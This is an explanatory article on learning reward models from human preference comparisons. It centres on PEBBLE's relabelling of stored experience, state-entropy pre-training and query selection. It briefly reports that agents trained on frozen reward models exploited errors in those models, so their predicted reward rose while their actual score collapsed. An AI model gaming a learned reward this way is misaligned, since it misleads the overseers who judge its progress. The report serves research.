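# Learning from Human Preferences with Little Feedback: Relabelling Past Experience and Unsupervised Pre-training in Reinforcement Learning

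## How an agent learns a reward from comparisons, and why labels are scarce

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person judges an artificial agent's behaviour, so nobody has to write the agent's goal as a formula. The person, or teacher, watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to assign a number, the reward, to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this idea up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They targeted tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or specify it exactly, and gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to write as a formula.

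Labels are scarce because each one takes a person's time. An agent may need millions of steps of practice, while a person can answer several hundred comparisons in an hour, so the main practical question is how few answers suffice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) proposed an algorithm of the same name that gets more out of each answer. The agent explores before the first question, and afterwards it keeps learning from all the experience it has gathered.

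### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, such as the angles and speeds of a simulated robot's joints, and chooses an action $a_t$, such as how hard to drive each motor. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

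In the ordinary form of the problem the environment also returns a reward $r_t$ at every step, a single number from a formula that a programmer wrote. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly rewards lose weight the further they are in the future. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in PEBBLE, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

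Writing the reward formula is often the hard part. Measuring some of its terms may require extra hardware. Lee and colleagues point to earlier robots that needed accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. An agent can also score well on the formula in ways its designer never intended. Preference-based methods do not assume that the environment supplies a reward, and learn one instead.

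Many algorithms first learn a Q-function from the rewards, then use it to improve the policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. With a good estimate of $Q$, the agent can improve its policy by shifting towards actions with higher values. The value of an action should equal the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the next state, so training adjusts the estimate to reduce the gap between the two.

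A transition is one step of experience, consisting of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. An on-policy algorithm learns only from transitions produced by its current policy and discards them once the policy changes. An off-policy algorithm stores transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws random batches from it, which can include transitions from much earlier versions of the policy. It can reuse these because the environment's response to an action does not depend on which policy chose the action.

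### Soft actor-critic and its stored transitions

PEBBLE relies on an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it partly because popular on-policy algorithms need new samples for every update, a cost that grows with the difficulty of the task. SAC trains two kinds of network side by side: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the Q-function. For each transition $(s, a, s', r)$ drawn from the replay buffer, the critic moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

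$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \left[ \bar{Q}(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s') \right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. The logarithm term adds a bonus that is larger when the policy gave the chosen action a lower probability, and the temperature $\alpha$ scales this bonus. SAC therefore trains the policy to earn a high reward while acting as randomly as the task allows, which helps it explore.

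When labels are scarce, it matters which parts of the target are stored and which are generated afresh. The next action $a'$ is drawn from the current policy, so the critic can still learn something about that policy from an old transition. The stored state, action and next state stay valid because they record what happened. The reward $r$ is also stored, and in ordinary reinforcement learning it stays valid because the reward function is fixed. A learned reward function changes, so PEBBLE rewrites the stored rewards whenever the reward model is updated.

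Reusing past experience has let real robots learn tasks within hours. A second paper from the same group, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), describes a small four-legged robot that learned to walk from 160,000 steps, about two hours of real time, without training in simulation first. A three-fingered robotic hand learned to turn a valve to a set position in three hours when the algorithm received the valve's position directly. PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, had taken 7.4 hours on the same task, but that figure comes from an earlier paper, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference between the algorithms. Soft actor-critic also learned faster than PPO in the 2018 paper's simulated benchmarks.

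### From comparisons to a reward

A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, which the teacher sees as a video clip. Designers choose its length. For example, PEBBLE uses 50 steps for simulated walking and running and 10 for robotic manipulation. A query is a request to compare two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and the answer is a label $y$. The label is $(1,0)$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$, $(0,1)$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. If the teacher cannot compare the two clips, the query yields no label.

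The reward model, a neural network $\hat{r}$, takes a state and an action and returns a number. Nobody ever tells it what that number should be. It learns indirectly, through a model of how rewards produce preferences which goes back to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952 on paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment, and take the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ to be

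$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Training then adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the labels, by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

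$$\mathcal{L} = - \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \, y(0) \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1) \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \, \right]$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 over one segment and to 1.0 over the other. The probability that the teacher prefers the first is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.731$. The loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if the teacher does prefer the first, and $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$ if the teacher prefers the second. Training pushes the two sums further apart with a strength of 0.269 in the first case, and closer together with a strength of 0.731 in the second. A label that the reward model already predicts with confidence therefore changes the model very little.

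The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.731, so when segments are of equal length, the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. Labels also convey little about the size of a difference in reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) notes that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and that the model can learn the difference only if the comparisons happen to include pairs that link the values in between. A label also doesn't show which moment of a clip decided the preference, so the model has to infer this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others.

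A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Ibarz and colleagues assume that annotators give 750 labels an hour, which yields a few hundred bits per person per hour, and they call this an inefficient way to get information from people. A numerical score would carry more information, but Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, a model that learned to predict comparisons also did much better than one that learned to predict scores, even when a program supplied the exact scores. They suspected that the varying scale of the rewards made the scores hard to fit. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

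Recent work makes the same trade-off. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes preferences as less informative than ratings but often more reliable. *PrefO2O* (October 2026) still uses segments, the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss in the form given here. It adds that a relative judgment is often easier to provide than a demonstration.

### Christiano and colleagues: 700 labels for a robot, 5,500 for a game

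Earlier researchers had taught agents from ratings and rankings, but on small problems and often with rewards built from hand-coded features. The 2017 work, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced those features with deep networks and ran three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in the environment and learns to maximise the predicted reward. The second picks pairs of segments from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and sends the updated model to the first.

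The team tested this on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, including a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared clips of one to two seconds and chose the one "in which better things happen". The average query took them three to five seconds. Each robotics task used 700 human labels and each game used 5,500, so each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

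Besides the contractors, the team used a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query by preferring the segment with the larger sum of the task's true reward, which the agent never sees. Researchers use scripted teachers because they answer immediately and because the true reward gives an exact measure of what the agent has learned. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that real human input is too slow for testing many candidate algorithms.

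With 700 labels, agents on the robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels they did slightly better than that, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On the ant task they were more useful, because the contractors had instructions to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

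The games were harder. Agents trained on scripted labels matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 labels, but never did so on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing to judge.

The experiments without a true reward best justify the method. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, a half-cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. In these experiments the researchers did the labelling themselves, so the figures come from teachers who knew exactly how the system worked.

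The teacher saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions in these experiments, according to the current version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives "about 0.1%". The larger figure is right for the games, where 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of a 50-million-step run.

Christiano's team chose on-policy algorithms, TRPO for the robots and A2C for the games, because the reward model changes while the policy trains and they wanted methods that tolerate this. An on-policy algorithm scores new experience with the latest reward model and then discards it. This keeps the policy from training on outdated rewards, but it also means the agent can't reuse past experience.

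### Ibarz and colleagues: adding demonstrations

A year later Ibarz and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the original one, addressed two weaknesses of the method. An annotator could give only a few hundred bits of feedback an hour, and an agent that explores at random sees little of its environment, so its clips all look alike and choosing between them conveys little. The group added a second kind of feedback, demonstrations by an expert game tester, with three to nine episodes for each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these, and only then did an annotator start to compare clips. The number of labels ranged from 1,133 to 6,800 per game, or between one and a half and nine hours of work at 750 labels an hour.

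With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations made the largest difference where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They can also do harm. In Enduro the expert played poorly, and imitating that play held the agent back. Demonstrations also require a person who can perform the task, a requirement that comparisons were meant to remove. Lee and colleagues object to demonstrations because good ones are hard to obtain, and look for better early clips through exploration instead.

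The Atari work matters to the history of PEBBLE for another reason. Its agent was already off-policy, a variant of deep Q-learning (DQN) with a replay buffer. The buffer held no rewards. Each time the agent drew a batch of transitions, the current reward model computed the rewards for that batch, so old experience always carried up-to-date rewards. PEBBLE's introduction claims to show "for the first time" that off-policy learning and unsupervised pre-training can make learning from human feedback much more efficient. Off-policy learning from preferences was not new in 2021, then. What Ibarz and colleagues had not shown was a clear gain from it. They set the scores of their agent without demonstrations beside those of the 2017 agent:

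| Game | Off-policy (DQN), 6,800 labels | On-policy (A2C), 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Each agent is far ahead in two games, and they are close in the other two, although the off-policy agent had 1,300 more labels. Each algorithm's performance varies so much from game to game that the table cannot show whether reusing experience saves labels.

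### Why slow learning uses up labels

Feedback efficiency is the performance an agent reaches for a given number of labels, and sample efficiency is the performance it reaches for a given number of steps in the environment. The two are linked because a reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to what the teacher has judged. As the policy improves, it reaches states that appear in none of the labelled clips, and the teacher has to judge some of the new behaviour too. An agent that needs more steps to become competent therefore needs supervision for longer.

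Both early Atari studies tested what happens when labelling stops too soon. In one variant, Christiano's team collected all the labels at the start of training, and the agents performed worse. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Ibarz's team froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward climbed while their actual score collapsed, because they exploited errors in the reward model that no new labels corrected. When labelling continued throughout training, the team saw no lasting exploitation of this kind.

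Labels have to be spread over the run, and a longer run tends to need more of them. In the 2017 robotics experiments, a quarter of the labels were for behaviour from an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate was proportional to $2{\times}10^6/(T + 2{\times}10^6)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far. The rate halved by the two-millionth frame but never reached zero. At that rate, a run of ten million frames would collect about 2.6 times as many labels after the first batch as a run of two million.

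Sample efficiency and feedback efficiency are only loosely linked, because an experimenter can fix the total number of queries in advance and let the agent keep training after they run out. Lee and colleagues nonetheless attribute the 2017 method's poor feedback efficiency to the poor sample efficiency of its on-policy algorithms, and their experiments are consistent with that view. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method with PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. But PEBBLE also explored before the first query and selected its queries differently, so this comparison alone doesn't show that it needed fewer labels because of off-policy learning.

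Christiano's team estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Their estimate is fair for a single run on a task that anyone can judge, with clips that take four seconds to judge. Labelling can take much longer on other tasks. In PEBBLE, the budgets for two simulated manipulation tasks, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, go up to 50,000 labels. At 750 labels an hour, one training run would take 67 hours of watching clips, and the published curves average ten runs.

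The problem remains. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a method that plans exploration around uncertainty, still describes the efficient use of human feedback as an open challenge. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies how to choose better queries, uses only scripted labels in its main experiments.

### The PEBBLE loop

PEBBLE keeps the reward model, the formula and the loss of the 2017 method and changes what happens around them. In outline:

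1. The agent explores its environment for a while without any feedback, driven by a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The teacher compares a batch of pairs of segments.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The new reward model relabels every transition in the replay buffer.
5. SAC updates the policy and the Q-function from the buffer, while the agent adds new transitions to it.
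6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat.

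## Exploring before any feedback is given

Clips of an untrained agent look alike because its policy chooses actions almost at random. On a simulated robot, random motor commands tend to cancel each other out, so the body twitches, falls over and stays on the ground. If the goal is to run, a teacher comparing two such clips has almost no basis for choosing between them. Lee and colleagues say this is why earlier preference-based methods needed many queries before the agent made visible progress.

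Labels for similar clips are also less accurate. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested this by labelling pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves. They answered 60 queries for each size of gap in true return, and their labels matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. They knew the tasks well, so less experienced teachers might do worse.

Before the agent has explored, even a correct label provides little information. If both clips show a robot lying down, the reward model learns something about lying down but nothing about running. PEBBLE's exploration phase gives the teacher a wider range of behaviour to compare, without the expert demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used.

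### State entropy as a substitute goal

Without a teacher or a task reward, the agent needs something else to maximise. PEBBLE uses an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. Its purpose is to raise the entropy of the states the agent visits:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability density of visited states at $s$. Entropy increases as the visits spread out. If the agent visited every point on a line of length $L$ equally often, the entropy would be $\log L$, so doubling the length would add $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

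State entropy differs from the randomness in actions that soft actor-critic already encourages. A robot can choose very random actions and still lie in one place. To reach unfamiliar states, such as standing upright or moving fast, it has to coordinate its motors over many steps. Maximising state entropy therefore encourages an agent to learn coordinated movement, although nobody has told it which movements are useful.

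However, $p(s)$ is unknown. The agent has only a finite list of visited states, and in a continuous space it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Dividing the space into a grid and counting visits to each cell is also impractical, because 20 state variables with ten intervals each would give $10^{20}$ cells.

### Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

Lee and colleagues use an estimator that avoids the grid and looks at the distances between states. Take one visited state $s_i$ out of $N$, and draw a ball around it that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour, at distance $d_i$. The ball holds about $k$ of the $N$ states, so its share of the total probability is roughly $k/N$. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density at $s_i$. In a space with $q$ variables the volume is $c_q d_i^{\,q}$, where $c_q$ is a constant that depends only on $q$.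 Taking the negative logarithm of each density and averaging gives

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{N \, c_q \, d_i^{\,q}}{k} + C_k,$$

where $C_k$ corrects a known bias and depends only on $k$.

Most of this formula has no effect on what the agent should do. Since $\log d_i^{\,q} = q \log d_i$, the estimate equals $q$ times the average of $\log d_i$, plus a constant for any fixed $N$, $k$ and $q$. To raise the estimated entropy, the agent has to raise the average logarithm of the distance from each state to its $k$-th neighbour. PEBBLE turns each state's contribution to this average into a reward:

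$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the stored states.

Suppose the state is a single number, $k = 1$, and the agent has visited 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The first three states each have a neighbour at distance 0.1, so their reward is $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. The nearest neighbour of 2.0 is 0.2, at distance 1.8, so its reward is $\log 1.8 = 0.59$, and the agent learns to go back towards 2.0. Once the agent has also visited 2.1, both outlying states have a neighbour at distance 0.1. Their reward drops to $-2.30$, the same as for the other states, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer them. With $k = 2$, their reward stays high for longer. The second-nearest neighbours of 2.0 and 2.1 are still 1.8 and 1.9 away, which gives rewards of 0.59 and 0.64.

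The logarithm limits the influence of extreme states. Making a state ten times as far from its neighbour adds only 2.30 to the reward, whether the distance grows from 0.1 to 1 or from 10 to 100. The agent can therefore gain as much reward by spreading out a dense cluster of states as by making a long excursion.

### The exploration phase in PEBBLE

The phase itself is ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

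1. The agent acts with its current policy and measures how far each new state lies from its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer.
2. It stores the transition in the buffer, with the logarithm of that distance as the reward.
3. Soft actor-critic trains on the buffer exactly as it would with a task reward.
4. After 10,000 steps the phase ends and hands the buffer and the policy to the main loop.

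PEBBLE also divides the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. In the example with four states, the standard deviation is 1.25, so the rewards of $-2.30$ and $0.59$ become $-1.84$ and $0.47$. The division preserves the order of the rewards and keeps their size similar across environments, which matters because soft actor-critic balances the reward against a bonus for random actions.

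An episode in PEBBLE's locomotion tasks lasts about 1,000 steps, so the exploration phase takes roughly ten episodes. It requires no labels, and Lee and colleagues count its steps in all their learning curves, so pre-trained agents get no uncounted practice time.

In PEBBLE's pseudocode, the stored intrinsic reward can become outdated, because a transition that led somewhere new keeps its high reward even after the agent has been there many times. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, avoid this by recomputing the distances among the states in each batch they draw. This keeps the reward current, but compares each state with only a small sample of past experience.

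### What the teacher gains and what the agent gains

After exploration, the teacher's first choices are between clips that may show a robot rolling, kicking or standing, and the first reward model covers a wider range of states. In the system built by Katkuri and colleagues, a vision-language model acts as the teacher and ranks still images of a simulated robot arm. The arm performs one trajectory of at most 500 steps between feedback sessions, so without a warm-up, they note, all the images in the first query would come from roughly one trajectory.

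The agent also keeps its policy, which can already produce organised movement, and its buffer of 10,000 transitions, which record how the body responds to different actions. Once relabelling has replaced the intrinsic rewards with predicted task rewards, the critic can start to learn the task from experience collected before anyone had specified it. The first labelled clips also come from this experience, so the new reward model has evidence about the states on which the critic first trains.

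The benefit to the teacher does not depend on the learning algorithm. To check this, Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to Preference PPO, their PPO version of the 2017 method. The added phase improved performance on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one. They mention no improvement on Cheetah, the third locomotion task. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) also combines state-entropy pre-training with Preference PPO, because the policy has no other guidance until the reward model has had some training.

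An off-policy agent should gain more from this exploration phase than an on-policy one, because it can use everything the phase produces. In the general algorithm that Lee and colleagues give with their B-Pref benchmark, an on-policy learner keeps the pre-trained policy and can show the varied clips to the teacher. But it empties its buffer at the end of every iteration, so it loses the exploratory transitions after they contribute to the first reward model.

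B-Pref also helps separate the effect of pre-training from that of the learning algorithm. In its experiments, PEBBLE and the on-policy Preference PPO both had an exploration phase and used the same rule for choosing queries. Preference PPO explored for 32,000 steps and PEBBLE for only 10,000, but PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest margins in robotic manipulation. Its lead therefore does not come from pre-training alone, although an ablation of PEBBLE on Quadruped found that pre-training does contribute.

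### When distance is a poor measure of novelty

The intrinsic reward depends on the units of the state variables. Suppose a robot's state consists of a joint angle that varies over 2 radians and a joint speed that varies over 20 radians per second. Two states at opposite ends of the angle range are 2 apart, which gives a reward of $\log 2 = 0.69$. Two at opposite ends of the speed range are 20 apart, which gives $\log 20 = 3.00$. The agent will therefore seek varied speeds more than varied postures. Recording speed in tens of radians per second would make both rewards 0.69, without any change to the robot or the task.

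This dependence on units is a flaw of the estimator more than of entropy as a goal. Multiplying one variable by a constant adds the same amount to the entropy of every distribution, so it would not change which policy has the highest exact entropy. The estimator, however, uses a ball with the same radius in every direction, and with a limited number of states the choice of units determines which of them count as neighbours. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation does not help, because the distance has already combined the variables by then. Lee and colleagues describe a plain Euclidean distance, mention no rescaling of individual variables, and report no experiment on how much the choice of units matters.

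Many unfamiliar states can also be useless for the task. A robot arm that should open a drawer can reach endless new positions by waving in the air, but the drawer moves only if the hand happens to pull the handle. A state entropy reward does not favor the states that matter to the teacher, and it cannot do so before the first label. *SENIOR* (2025) addresses this later in training with an intrinsic reward for states that are both unfamiliar and preferred by people. This reward cannot improve the first queries because it depends on preference labels.

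Choosing a distance is even harder with images. A change in lighting alters every pixel, while a small object moving across a table alters only a few, so distance between raw images is a poor guide to how different two situations are. The agent needs a representation, a shorter list of numbers computed from the image, in which distances reflect those differences. *SENIOR* cites earlier work that measured nearest-neighbour distances on the output of a random encoder, an untrained network. The B-Pref benchmark leaves images out because learning a representation would add a separate problem.

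Katkuri and colleagues avoid the difficulty, even though their teacher judges rendered images, because the warm-up measures distances between states that the simulator supplies. A physical robot with a camera could measure its own joint angles but might not have the drawer's position, so the same warm-up could not directly reward it for moving the drawer. Katkuri and colleagues also acknowledge a more immediate obstacle to using the warm-up outside a simulator, which is that the robot acts without any feedback and may do undesirable things. They keep the warm-up because their experiments are simulated.

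### Skills, populations and other alternatives

Maximising state entropy is still a common way to start. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), a study of labelling errors, fills the replay buffer this way before the teacher gives any preferences. *LEMUR* (July 2026), which learns several objectives at once, uses the same logarithmic reward. Since exploration doesn't depend on the task, one buffer can supply clips for all of LEMUR's reward models.

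Mu and colleagues argue that a wide spread of states is not enough. State entropy pools all the visits together, so a single erratic policy can score well by wandering everywhere, while any two clips of it look equally erratic. They propose to learn a set of distinct skills. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ receives an extra input $z$, which selects the skill, and the intrinsic reward becomes

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s).$$

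The term $-\log p(s)$ rewards rare states, as before. The other term uses a learned model $q$ of which states belong to which skill, and rewards the agent for staying in states typical of its current skill. Together, the two terms push the skills to cover many states between them while each remains recognisable. The method then shows the teacher clips from different skills. It also estimates which of 50 sampled skills earns the highest predicted reward, and starts learning the task from that skill.

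Their main version uses APS, an existing skill-discovery algorithm, which also changes the distance by comparing learned features instead of raw state variables. APS scales each feature vector to length one, so no two vectors can be more than 2 apart and a variable cannot dominate the distance just because its numbers are large. It also averages the distances to several neighbours and adds 1 before taking the logarithm, which keeps the reward finite when two states coincide.

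Skill pre-training improved results on a Quadruped running task under both query-selection rules tested. The scripted teacher in these tests answered at random when two trajectories had similar returns. Two other skill-discovery algorithms, DIAYN and CIC, worked about as well as APS. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the teacher made no errors, so its advantage does not come only from avoiding confusing pairs.

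These results do not show whether skill pre-training is better than state-entropy exploration. In the ablation, the agents without skill pre-training had no pre-training. In the comparison with PEBBLE, the skill-based agents explored for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps, 56 to 111 times as many as PEBBLE's 9,000. The extra practice may explain part of the gain. It is easy to run in a simulator and needs no labels, but on a physical robot it would take far longer than the ten episodes of PEBBLE's exploration phase. A fair test would give both methods the same number of exploration steps.

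*PB²* (2025) uses a population of policies to get varied behaviour. Each policy has its own buffer and maximises its own state-entropy reward during pre-training, and a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policies apart, helps to keep them different. The clips then come from several agents that behave differently, but the method has to train all of them.

*SEMDICE* (2025) also uses state entropy, but seeks a single policy whose own visits cover the state space as evenly as possible. PEBBLE instead measures a state's novelty against the whole buffer, which mixes the visits of every policy so far. That mixture matters when choosing clips from the buffer, whereas an on-policy agent that discards old experience would need its current policy to visit a broad range of states. *SEMDICE* addresses pre-training for reinforcement learning in general, where the task reward arrives later,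 rather than preference learning specifically.

*UBP2* explores where its agent is uncertain while the agent learns from preferences, rather than in a separate phase beforehand. The agent starts with no collected experience, pre-trained reward model or pre-trained model of the environment. The paper calls this setup a more realistic test of feedback efficiency.

### How many labels theory requires after exploration

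None of the experiments so far show how much exploration is enough. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for a simplified setting. Its algorithm, REGIME, collects all its trajectories before the teacher labels any of them. Each trajectory is a complete episode, and the teacher compares two at a time.

The proof needs three main assumptions. First, the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state and action, where the algorithm knows the features but must learn the weights. Second, the teacher answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Third, a separate exploration procedure can learn a model of how the environment responds to actions without any reward, and this model is accurate on average for every policy under consideration.

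Given that model, REGIME can predict the features that each policy would produce on average. It looks for pairs of policies whose predicted features differ in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. If $\delta$ is the difference between the features of two policies, the algorithm picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}, \qquad \text{then updates} \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma + \delta \delta^\top.$$

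The matrix $\Sigma$ records what the chosen pairs already cover. For example, with two features and $\Sigma$ starting as the identity matrix, a first pair that differs by $(1, 0)$ scores 1. After the update, the same pair scores only 0.71, while a pair that differs by $(0, 1)$ still scores 1, so the algorithm explores the second feature next. REGIME then runs the chosen policies to collect the trajectories, sends all the pairs to the teacher at once, fits the weights to the answers and computes a policy for the learned reward.

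To find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it is enough to have

$$N_{\text{labels}} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and the formula also leaves out the length of an episode and the bounds on the features and weights. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels, and so does doubling the number of features. The number of states and actions does not appear. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), which asks for labels while it is still learning how the environment works, has a bound of $\tilde{O}((|S|^2|A|d + \kappa^2 d^2)/\varepsilon^2)$ labels, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. REGIME needs about as many trajectories, but it learns the environment from unlabelled experience and uses the teacher only for the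 reward.

The factor $\kappa$, which measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve can become, is much less encouraging. It equals $2 + e^{r} + e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the largest possible total reward of a trajectory. (The paper prints $2r$ in the exponents, which does not follow from its definition of $\kappa$.) The value of $\kappa$ is about 5 for $r = 1$ and about 150 for $r = 5$. Since the bound contains $\kappa^2$, this increase in $\kappa$ alone multiplies the bound by about 870. When one trajectory is far better than the other, the teacher's answer is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the gap.

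Zhan and colleagues reduce this factor by letting the teacher compare two actions in the same state. The exponential then depends on how much reward the agent can lose through a single action if it acts perfectly afterwards, which is often far less than the total reward of an episode. But the teacher has to judge an action by its long-term consequences, which is harder than judging a clip of what happened.

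Zhan and colleagues name PEBBLE as a practical example of the same framework, but it only loosely resembles REGIME. PEBBLE's neural network learns the reward from raw states rather than known features, so there is no fixed $d$ to put into the bound. PEBBLE also spreads its exploration over states, whereas REGIME spreads it over the features that can affect the reward, and would ignore an arm waving in the air if no feature depended on it. Finally, PEBBLE keeps asking the teacher for labels. With a budget of 1,400 labels on Walker, it asks for 140 per session, so only the first tenth of the labels must come from the exploration phase.

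The theorem still helps to explain an earlier result. Christiano's team found that agents did worse when all the labels were collected at the start of training. REGIME also collects all its labels at once, but it provably succeeds because its trajectories already cover every direction in which the reward could vary. Ten episodes of state-entropy exploration don't guarantee that coverage, and a robot that has only just learned to stand cannot yet produce a good run for the teacher to judge.

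## Choosing which clips to compare, and when to ask

After the exploration phase, the replay buffer contains far more possible comparisons than anyone could answer. Thirty episodes of 1,000 steps contain about 28,500 segments of 50 steps, which form about 400 million pairs. A teacher with a budget of 1,400 queries can judge three or four pairs in every million. If some pairs are more useful than others, a good selection rule reduces the number of labels needed, and running it takes computing time but no human time.

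### The ideal query

The ideal query is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Its expected value of information (EVOI) is the average improvement over the possible answers. For a query $q$,

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, V(\pi_{q,y}) - V(\pi).$$

Here $P(y \mid q)$ is the probability of the answer $y$, $\pi$ is the policy the agent would learn without asking, $\pi_{q,y}$ is the policy it would learn after that answer, and $V$ is a policy's expected return. Suppose the agent would reach a return of 500 without the query, and the query has two equally likely answers. If one answer would raise the return to 540 and the other would change nothing, the query is worth 20. A query whose answers all lead to the same policy is worth nothing, even if the answer is hard to predict.

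Computing this value would require retraining the reward model for each possible answer to each candidate pair, training a new policy on that model and estimating the policy's return. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers, choosing one query would take 2,000 training runs. Lee and colleagues call the calculation intractable because it averages over every trajectory that the updated policy might produce. Christiano and colleagues left it to future work and instead selected pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, which they describe as "a crude approximation". Their method doesn't take the policy into account, and neither do the other selection rules that PEBBLE and B-Pref test.

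### Practical selection rules

Uniform sampling picks pairs of clips at random from the buffer. It needs no reward model and almost no computation, so another rule is worth using only if it performs better.

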